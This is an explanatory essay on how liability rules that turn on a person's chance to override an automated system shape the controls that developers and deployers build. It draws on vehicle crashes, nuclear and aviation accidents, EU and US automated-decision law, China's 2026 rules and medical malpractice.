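# How liability that depends on a human's chance to override shapes AI control interfaces

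## Rules that assign responsibility by the chance to intervene

Override-based rules are legal and professional rules under which responsibility for harm caused by an automated system depends on whether a person had a chance to intervene. They apply, for example, to a driver who could have braked or a doctor who could have refused to sign. Override controls are the features that let a person approve, correct, take over from or stop the system. The developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, decide which of these controls exist. The developer of a vehicle or medical device is its manufacturer, and the deployer might be a hospital or a robotaxi operator. Both can learn the rules before they make their choices, so a rule about who pays after an accident may also change which controls the driver has.

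A March 2025 crash in China's Anhui province shows the problem. A Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway while its driver-assistance feature steered and held the speed. According to the sequence Carscoops published, the car gave an obstacle warning and began to brake at 10:44:24 p.m. One second later the driver took control, steering left by 22 degrees with the brake at 31%, which rose to 38% after another second. The car hit a concrete barrier about three seconds after the takeover, still travelling at 97 kilometres an hour according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. All three people on board died. According to Xiaomi's initial account, reported by Fortune (2025), the feature had been on for less than 20 minutes and the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel.

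In a dispute over who should pay for a crash like this, the manufacturer could point out that the driver had a warning, a wheel and a brake, was in control at the moment of impact, and used little more than a third of the available braking. The families could answer that a car at that speed covers 32 metres every second, and that someone who has only been watching needs time to work out what the obstacle is. The log is consistent with both accounts. The court's decision could also affect what the manufacturer builds next, because if the driver bears the whole loss for having been able to steer, including a steering wheel helps protect the manufacturer from liability as well as protecting the people in the car.

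### Four kinds of override control

The same four kinds of control appear in very different settings. The table includes software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or buying things online.

| Control | In a car | In a clinic | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The driver confirms a lane change that the car proposes | A doctor signs a drug order that software drafted | The user answers an approval prompt, a message asking for permission, before the agent deletes files |
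| Correct | The driver nudges the wheel while lane-centring stays on | A radiologist redraws the outline of a tumour | The user edits the agent's plan |
| Take over | The driver brakes and drives on by hand | A nurse switches a pump to manual dosing | The user completes the payment personally |
| Stop | A robotaxi passenger presses the pull-over button | A nurse halts the pump | An administrator revokes the agent's access |

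These controls give people quite different amounts of power. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the difference using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the machine as a program that at certain points passes a question to an outside "oracle", here the human, and continues with whatever answer comes back. A question counts as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. If there are no real questions, the person can only let the machine run or halt it, which they call trivial monitoring. If there is one real question, at the very end, they call it an endpoint action, in which the machine does its part and the human does the rest. If there is more than one, the work passes back and forth, and they call it an involved interaction. Their example is a route planner, which can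 offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the trip with the driver from the departure time onwards.

The scheme is useful because you can learn little from a button's label about which of these it is. An approval prompt is trivial monitoring if refusal ends the task, but it gives the user some say over the result if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another way.

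An override is effective if a person in the real setting can use it in time to prevent a meaningful share of harms. It is nominal if it exists on paper or on screen but the person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to use it well. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. They count too little reaction time as a failure of the process, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as a failure of the human component. This distinction matters for liability because someone other than the person at the controls usually designed the process.

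### Negligence, product liability and levels of automation

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the harm. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defect in the product. In many legal systems the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, though courts differ over how to test for a defect. A single crash can lead to both kinds of claim, one against the driver and one against the manufacturer.

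For cars, responsibility also depends on the grade of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. The SU7's feature was Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must answer a takeover request, a signal to resume control within a set time (some laws call it a transition demand). At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city.

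At Level 2 the driver is formally responsible all the time, but how good a chance the driver has to intervene depends partly on the manufacturer. In February 2024 a Ford in hands-free Level 2 mode hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). The Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds. In the last five seconds the Ford's driver looked at the road for about a second at most, and the final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

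The investigators concluded that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to see the Honda and begin to avoid it, and named his failure to respond as the probable cause. They also found that Ford's monitoring camera set off an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and that a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The driver had twelve seconds in which to act and had received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash, but the system classed him as attentive over the last five seconds. The NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars detect short distractions that add up. A liability rule that considers only whether the driver had time to override the system gives Ford no reason to fix the timer.

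### Last clear chance

The idea that the last person able to prevent a harm should answer for it is much older than automation. In the early nineteenth century, English courts awarded no damages to people whose own carelessness had contributed to their injury. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), Forrester had put a pole in the road while repairing his house, and Butterfield rode into it at speed at twilight. Butterfield lost because a careful rider could have seen the pole in time.

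*Davies v. Mann* (1842) softened this rule. Davies had left his donkey beside the road with its legs tied, and a wagon travelling at a "smartish pace" ran into it and killed it. Although Davies had been careless too, the court let him recover damages because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. Lawyers came to call this the doctrine of last clear chance.

The rule rests on two ideas, one about causation and one practical. By the time the wagon arrived, Davies's mistake was a fixed part of the scene, and only the wagon's driver still had a choice to make. It also makes sense to put the cost on whoever can still prevent the harm, because an incentive to be careful is most useful to that person.

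The doctrine moves the whole loss from one side to the other. Someone who was badly at fault early on pays nothing if someone slightly at fault came later, and the outcome can depend on a fine argument about who could have done what in which second. Shared-fault rules, which American lawyers call comparative negligence, removed most of the need for the doctrine. Under these rules, a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If the loss is $1 million and the court puts 30% of the fault on the driver and 70% on the manufacturer, they bear $300,000 and $700,000. Britain adopted shared-fault rules by statute in 1945 and most American states followed later in the century, though a few still bar a careless claimant from recovering anything.

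The doctrine also works differently once a machine is involved. In 1842 it helped the injured party against the person who came along last. With an automated car, the last person is usually the driver, so the same reasoning helps the manufacturer. The manufacturer also has a great deal of say in when the driver gets control back, whereas Davies had no say in when the wagon's driver would first see the donkey. In *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper, 刘 (2026) described it as common in recent crashes for driver assistance to switch off one second before impact, leaving a driver who was legally responsible all along in sole control. The headline's phrase for this means roughly "dumping the blame at the moment of danger". The driver then has the last chance to avoid the crash, but it is hard to call that chance clear.

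### Four forms of override-based rule

Fault and shared-fault rules in tort, the law of civil wrongs, are the most general rules of this kind. A recent example is the opinion on disputes involving AI that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) presents it as the first such set of rules from any country's highest court. As 安 (2026) explains in *读懂最高法新规*, victims can claim from the driver and the manufacturer together when a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with the driver's fault. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each then pays according to their responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine it. The driver's moment at the wheel therefore no longer clears the manufacturer of liability for a defect, but it can still reduce the manufacturer's share. A control that cuts that share from, say, 70% to 50% saves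 money for the company that installed it.

Chinese criminal law is even stricter about treating the human as the driver. 安 describes a man who, in September 2025, turned on driver assistance while drunk, fitted a device to defeat the monitoring, and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Under the guiding case, driver assistance cannot replace the human as the driver.

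Statutory handover rules divide responsibility by time. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, sent to the legislature in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while an automated-driving function is active, as 刘 reports. The ordinary rules would apply when the function is off or the car has only driver assistance. Under a rule like this, using an override to take control of the car can also change which rules apply.

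Investigators already reason similarly about Level 2 cars. After a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver told police that the self-driving feature had been on. Federal investigators found that he had overridden the feature by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Condon (2026) based the headline *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* on this finding.

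Human-review exemptions lift regulatory duties from a system because a person reviews its output. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects when they are based solely on automated processing, so a deployer can avoid the restriction by giving a person a real part in the decision. American law exempts some clinical software on related grounds. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Chiodo and colleagues object that both European provisions treat the human in the loop too simply, ignoring differences between setups. The term "in the loop" covers both a person who can only halt the process and one who works through the decision.

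Professional duties form the fourth group. A doctor who signs a treatment order is held to the standard of a competent doctor, even if software recommended the treatment, and a lawyer is responsible for the citations in a brief that software wrote. The approval control matters most here because the duty comes with the signature. The hospital, as the doctor's employer, may also have to pay. It also decides how many orders the doctor has to get through in an hour, which limits how carefully the doctor can check each one before signing.

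### What designers can do, and four views of what they will do

A developer or deployer facing such a rule can respond in three broad ways. It can remove the control, as a manufacturer does when it sells a car without a steering wheel. It can keep a nominal control. Or it can build an effective one, for example by warning the driver earlier, monitoring the driver better, or giving each reviewer fewer decisions.

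Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that law already regularly affects whether humans stay in automated decisions. They list liability rules both among the laws that encourage keeping a human and among those that discourage it. We therefore cannot tell from legal theory alone which response to expect, and there are four main views.

Some argue that override-based rules give firms a reason to keep a human who cannot really intervene, because that person absorbs the blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Others expect the rules to lead firms to leave controls out, since a firm that gives its own staff the power to intervene may be liable when they fail to use it. A more hopeful group thinks the outcome depends on how the rules are drafted, and that firms will build working controls if the law gives them credit only for controls that work.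 Still others think liability is a minor influence, and that cost, speed and the contracts between developers and deployers determine most of the interface's design.

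## The case that these rules keep a human who cannot really intervene

When an accident happens, a firm would rather someone else paid for it. If courts look first to the person at the controls, a firm gains some protection by putting a person there, however poor the controls are. Crootof and colleagues make a detailed legal case that this gives firms a reason to keep operators who cannot intervene.

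Their argument starts from the fact that when an automated system causes harm, somebody may face a lawsuit, a fine or a prosecution. They say judges tend to blame the human who was involved at the time, and cite the law professor Ryan Calo, who observed that American judges regularly attribute accidents involving robots to a person in the loop rather than to the machine or its designers. A designer who knows this can expect to pay less if there is such a person, even if that person could not have changed the outcome. The person only needs some nominal control, so that blaming them looks fair.

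Some made-up numbers show how this could affect a design. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident over its life, which is an expected loss of $10,000. With no driver, the manufacturer bears all of it. Now add a steering wheel that nobody could use in time, and suppose courts put 60% of the fault on the driver. Accidents are just as common, but the manufacturer's expected bill falls to $4,000. Better warnings might then let drivers prevent half the accidents, which would avoid $5,000 of harm per car. The manufacturer pays only 40% of the harm, though, so it would save $2,000. If the warnings cost $3,000, it has no reason to fit them, even though they are worth more than they cost. (Buyers who understood the difference might pay extra for the warnings, which would restore some of the incentive.)

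### Avoiding regulation and shielding decisions

Absorbing liability is one of three mechanisms that Crootof and colleagues describe. In another, a human can keep a system out of expensive regulation, because the law often regulates software that advises a person less strictly than software that acts alone. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, worked closely with regulators to make sure it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

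The remaining mechanism protects the decision itself from challenge. People who have won cases against American governments over algorithms have mostly won on procedural grounds. Houston's school district, for example, used an algorithm to score its teachers, and such scores could affect pay, tenure and dismissal. In 2017 a federal court accepted that the secrecy of the calculation could violate the teachers' right to due process. If a district has a head teacher consider the score and sign the dismissal, it can answer that a person made the decision and can give reasons for it, even if the head teacher always follows the score.

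Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the human responsible may be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They object that a firm can be just as protected from liability when the person has none of these.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took her term from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the human operator. She developed the idea from two accidents in which operators did make serious mistakes, but the systems they were running gave them little help.

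At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as planned. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Workers had also left valves on a backup supply shut after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

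The pump switch worked, but the operators lacked the information to use it well, so it was a nominal override even though it had a large effect. Newspapers still blamed the accident on human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and called for better control-room design, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

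The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on their Airbus as it flew from Brazil to France. The autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped blocking manoeuvres that could stall the plane. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up. A voice announced a stall, and the correct response was to push the nose down.

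By then several alarms were going off. Neither pilot could feel the other's control stick move, so neither could tell that the other was steering the opposite way. When the wings reached an angle of 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, making it seem that the right action had caused the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

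Elish connects this crash to two American aviation rules. One makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the autopilot flies nearly all the way. Under the other, a certification rule, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Both are override-based rules. Under the certification rule, a failure in how pilots and autopilots work together counts against the pilots, because the autopilot has met its requirements.

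Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The overdoses happened after technicians entered commands in a way that set off a software error. The display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault.

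If the technicians' ignorance protected them, then a person with no warning and no useful control attracts little blame, and a firm looking for protection would want someone who visibly had both. An alarm and a brake pedal would be enough, even if the alarm came too late. But three cases are limited evidence for this, and Elish says she studied how Americans perceive blame, not legal liability. Experiments have since tested more directly how people assign blame.

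### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classed her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the operator during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before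 impact. Vasquez had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

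Still, the investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash, without any help from the alarm. They also wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The override therefore looks effective for a driver who never looks away, but much less so for the people who actually have to sit through hours of uneventful driving.

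The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on another phone. One of them told the court that, with a single employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

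The prosecution fits Elish's account well, since only the safety driver faced charges. The financial outcome fits it less well, because Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Employers also generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, so an employed safety driver gives a firm less financial protection than a customer driving their own car.

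### The word "solely" in Article 22

Rules on automated decisions give a firm a more direct reason to add a person, because the rules may then not apply to the decision at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's software refuses a loan and a clerk clicks to confirm, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the decision still counts as solely automated.

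Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that "solely" could be read literally, so that even nominal human involvement would take a decision outside the article. Margot Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, disagreed, citing guidance from European data protection regulators that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk routinely applies the software's profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

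The guidance does not bind courts, and it leaves firms another way to avoid Article 22. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out that the article applies to the final decision, so a firm could automate the earlier steps and leave a person to choose from the remaining options. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Involving a person at the lender does not by itself exempt such a score from the article.

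The dispute shows that a firm could plausibly have expected a token reviewer to save it trouble, and that regulators took the risk seriously enough to write against it, but it does not show how many firms used one.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence of what firms actually did. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates.

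The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, this means an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer whose recruiters officially give the score no more weight than an interview can conclude that the law does not apply. Two firms could therefore use the same software and have different legal duties because they describe their recruiters' role differently.

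Researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied how the law was working by having 155 students check 391 employers as a job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found published audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises the researchers' conclusion that the law was falling far short of its goals.

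The researchers listed seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, and did not conclude that hundreds of employers were using human recruiters to avoid the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have done the audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Only the seventh explanation, that the employer had decided its system was out of scope, fits the argument about token humans. Even then, the employer could be right, because its recruiters may really make up their own minds. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

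Weak enforcement could explain much of the silence. The city relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Fines would total at most $547,500 a year by their calculation, while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which discrimination is usually suspected, which might mean that employers with worse results did not publish them. A state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer that expects no inspection has little need for a token recruiter as an excuse for not publishing an audit.

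### How California defines human involvement

Some lawmakers have tried to rule out token reviewers by defining what a reviewer must be able to do. A 2022 Colorado law on government use of facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of certain decisions by trained people with the authority to alter them. California's privacy regulator adopted broader rules in 2025, covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that already use it have until January 2027 to comply.

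Under the California rules, a business can avoid the duties only if its human involvement meets three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal without reading the file fails the test, and one who has to ask a manager before reversing a refusal probably fails it too.

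This covers information, skill and authority, which are most of what separates an effective override from a nominal one. The rules are weak on time because they set no minimum per case. A recruiter who has to review 400 applications in a day could have the right training and full authority, and the regulator would have to show that the recruiter was doing no real analysis. The definition also matters more than it would have under an earlier draft, which covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part, so whether the duties apply now depends largely on the reviewer's role.

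### Did designers act on the incentive?

The legal analysis shows that a firm can gain from keeping a person who cannot intervene, but not that any firm has kept one for that reason. Crootof and colleagues come closest to making that claim, about Tesla. US regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot feature stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, and Crootof and colleagues write that setting the driver up for blame "may be precisely what Tesla intended". The timing could also have a more ordinary explanation, since a system is most likely to give up control when it can no longer handle the road, which will often be just before a crash.

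Uber's reasons for its choices before the Tempe crash are better documented, and they were mostly technical. It delayed braking because it feared false alarms, and it turned off Volvo's braking system because the radars might interfere with each other. It removed the second operator after a new tablet made logging easier. The NTSB did not report that anyone had wanted a person to blame, but companies seldom write down such motives, so this is weak evidence either way.

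There are also many ordinary reasons to have a person in the loop. Two international road treaties require vehicles to have a driver, and only certain professionals may prescribe drugs. Software still fails in unfamiliar situations. Professional bodies want to protect their members' jobs, and some people think machines should not make important decisions about humans. Crootof and colleagues discuss all of these reasons themselves, and they accept that liability can sometimes push people out of the loop.

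Those who hold this view can reply that it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Elish writes that operators can become crumple zones "accidentally or intentionally". A firm might put someone at the controls for good reasons and then discover that this person gets the blame when things go wrong. It then has less reason to spend money on better alarms or shorter shifts. Htin argues similarly that laws requiring human oversight demand that someone be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. A social worker using a risk algorithm may be blamed for overriding it if a tragedy follows, and for relying on it if it turns out to be biased. Htin would make the organisation liable for putting people in this position without designing the system around what they can actually do.

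This version of the argument is more modest and easier to defend, but what Uber did after the crash counts against it. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing there eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, more than four years before Vasquez's plea, it put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also phased out the one-second delay. Having an operator to blame did not remove the pressure to fix the controls, at least after a death reported around the world. The stronger claim, that firms keep useless controls because of the liability rules, would need evidence of firms that changed their controls when the rules changed.

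## The case that these rules lead to the removal of controls

A firm that worries about paying for accidents can also remove the override control. It might do so because users sometimes make things worse when they intervene, and the firm has to pay for their mistakes. The person who has the control might want it removed too, because courts find it easier to blame someone who could have intervened.

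The first reason comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Grounding the case for a European approach*, Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that when a legislature decides who pays for crashes, it also influences what kind of car people build and buy. They distinguish Type-1 cars, in which the user can switch the automated driving on and off, from Type-2 cars, in which no human takes any part in the driving and the occupant has no controls. A Type-2 car isn't necessarily more advanced. Both might drive themselves equally well on any road, and the Type-1 car might have a steering wheel only because some people enjoy driving.

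### Owner liability and manufacturer liability

Bertolini and Riccaboni compare two possible rules. Under one, the owner pays for every accident the car causes, whether or not the owner was driving. They expect such an owner to want a Type-1 car, because someone who pays either way will want to decide how much risk to take. An owner who likes driving can drive manually and pay a higher insurance premium.

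Under the other rule, the manufacturer pays for every accident, including those the user causes. When a user takes the wheel, the manufacturer in effect insures a driver it did not choose and cannot train. It will therefore prefer a Type-2 car, or will limit human intervention to situations where safety requires it. But if people with a brake pedal prevent more harm than they cause, the manufacturer has a good reason to keep the pedal.

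The prediction that owner liability favours Type-1 cars seems weaker, because it holds only if enough owners want to drive. If the computer drives better than the owner, insurers will charge more for manual driving, and an owner who finds driving dull might buy a car without a wheel.

The paper also contains a mathematical model, but the model is about whether people will buy automated cars in the first place. It divides responsibility for an accident between the user (R_U), the producer (R_P) and whoever runs the road infrastructure (R_I). The user's expected liability is

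R_U + E × (R_P + R_I)

where E runs from 0, for a legal system that always makes the right party pay, to 1, for one that leaves the whole bill with the user. Suppose the user is responsible for 20% of the harm, the producer for 70% and the infrastructure operator for 10%. If E is 0.5, because suing a manufacturer is slow and expensive, the user expects to pay 20% plus half of the other 80%, or 60% in total. Buyers who foresee this will put off buying an automated car until it drives much better than they do.

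Having a switch also increases R_U. Unlike someone in a Type-2 car, the user can be at fault for turning the automation on in bad conditions or for failing to take over after a warning.

This is theoretical work, and Bertolini and Riccaboni did not measure any manufacturer's design choices. The step from "this party pays" to "this type of car wins" is a verbal argument that the equations don't cover. There is a bigger problem with using it here, which is that neither of their two rules is override-based. Both make one party pay whether or not anyone could have intervened. When they look at real laws that do give weight to the user's choices, a German law of 2017 and a British one of 2018, they expect those laws to favour Type-1 cars, which keep their controls. (The German law also required that drivers be able to override the system at any time, so a car with no controls would have been illegal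 anyway.)

Their argument therefore supports only the claim that a manufacturer will like user controls less once it has to pay for what users do with them. An override-based rule usually reduces what the manufacturer has to pay, so we need the second reason to explain why such a rule would lead anyone to remove a control.

### Giving up control to avoid liability

If liability depends on whether a company could have prevented a harm, the company may be better off without the means to prevent it. American online services faced this problem in the 1990s. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe much like a bookshop because it carried a newsletter without reviewing it first, and found it not liable for a defamatory article it had no reason to know about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which could be liable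 for what users wrote on its bulletin board, because it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and board leaders who could delete messages.

The service that tried to keep its boards clean was therefore in a worse legal position than the one that didn't review posts. A cautious lawyer might have advised other services to stop moderating. Congress reversed the Prodigy result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, so there was little time to see how many would stop.

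Crootof and colleagues give two examples of organisations that did keep people out. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of the material it collected, on the theory that sorting by machine alone was not a "search" under the Constitution. YouTube purportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would raise the expectation of a proper, and expensive, fair-use analysis. Crootof and colleagues hedge both accounts, and both organisations had so much material that they might have automated the work anyway.

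The analogy with online services doesn't fit carmakers very well. A service that stops moderating gives up its own control, and the person who wrote the post is still liable for it. A carmaker that removes the steering wheel gains control, because it takes that control from the driver.

The argument fits a deployer with its own staff better. Suppose a robotaxi operator hires people to watch its cars remotely and gives them a stop button. If an employee fails to press it in time, the victim can sue over that employee's carelessness, and the operator will usually have to pay. Without the remote staff, the victim has to show that the car was defective or that the operator was careless to run it unwatched. The second claim limits what the operator can gain by removing the button, because a court might decide that operating without one was careless. A company that puts cars on public roads has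 a duty to take reasonable care, whereas CompuServe had no general duty to read what it carried.

### Passengers who would rather not have a button

The argument is strongest for passengers. Someone riding home drunk in a robotaxi doesn't want to drive, and any control that makes them look like the driver is a legal risk. In Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*, the law professor William Widen gives the example of a button in Waymo's app that makes the car pull over before the destination. He says surprisingly little control is enough for someone to count as a driver under the law. In his view, "the presence of the feature is what creates the risk", even if the rider never presses the button.

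Removing the button might not be enough to protect passengers from liability. Under California's vehicle code, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A passenger arguably does that just by ordering a ride. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that passengers would not take on responsibility for injuries or damage its cars caused. This is reassuring about compensation, but Widen also worries about criminal charges such as drunk-driving manslaughter, which a company can't take on for its customers. The Gazetteer article mentions no passenger who has faced such a charge.

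The risk may be greater for people who own the car they ride in. Widen and Wolf (2025), in *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, warn that someone can be liable without fault merely for owning an automated vehicle or being able to control it. They want manufacturers to treat legal outcomes as part of the design specification. If a company sells a car as suitable for taking drunk people home, its engineers and lawyers should work out together which features would protect the occupant from prosecution and civil claims. Locking the steering wheel and pedals until the trip ends might be one such feature.

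A Level 3 car needs controls so that the driver can respond to takeover requests. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) warns that a court could hold this driver responsible even while the automation is on, whatever the manufacturer intended, because "Mercedes does not dictate the parameters of criminal law". A buyer worried about this liability can leave the feature off or wait for a car that needs no driver.

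Bertolini and Riccaboni expect a liable owner to want controls, because their owner pays for every crash and being able to brake could save the owner money. Widen's passenger pays only if a court decides that the passenger had control, so being able to brake could make the passenger liable. Override-based rules assign liability as in Widen's case, so they give users a reason to refuse a control.

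Refusing a stop button could be dangerous, though, because the passenger couldn't get out if they felt ill or stop the car if they saw it heading for a cyclist. Widen and Wolf also propose changing the law to give owners who ride in their automated cars the kind of federal protection that car rental companies already have against liability for their customers' accidents. A passenger with that protection would have much less reason to fear the button. It is also unclear how much users' fears affect designs now. Most passengers probably don't know about the legal risk, so they wouldn't look for a robotaxi with fewer buttons to avoid it.

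### Doctors who stop overriding the machine

Doctors can't simply give up their power to disagree with software, but they might stop using that power. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau explained how malpractice law could lead to this. A doctor commits malpractice by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care expected of a competent doctor.

That standard changes with technology. In 1910, a court in Washington State held that the lack of an x-ray was not enough on its own to decide a case, after hearing that x-rays were used only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence claim. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic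 software to spread easily too, because a hospital can send its scans to a remote computer instead of buying a large machine.

If software becomes clearly better than doctors at reading scans, using it becomes part of what a competent doctor does, and a doctor who ignores it is negligent. When a doctor disagrees with the software about a particular patient, she can follow it or override it. If she follows it and it is wrong, she has done what competent doctors do, and the patient will struggle to win a case against her. If she overrides it and she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software has a better record than she does. Froomkin and colleagues call this "a terrible malpractice risk".

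The legal risk can discourage even good overrides. A doctor might be right about 90% of scans and her software about 95%, but on this scan she has noticed a smudge that the software seems to have read as a tumour. She is 80% sure that it has made a mistake. The patient would be better off if she acted on her own judgment, but she has a one in five chance of being wrong and having to defend herself in court. If she says nothing, she is fairly safe from liability whether or not the software is right.

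A doctor would still have to catch obvious mistakes. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it suggested that Toronto was a city in the United States. A doctor who accepted a diagnosis that bad would be negligent under any standard. Doctors would therefore keep overriding obvious errors but stop overriding subtle ones, which most need an expert.

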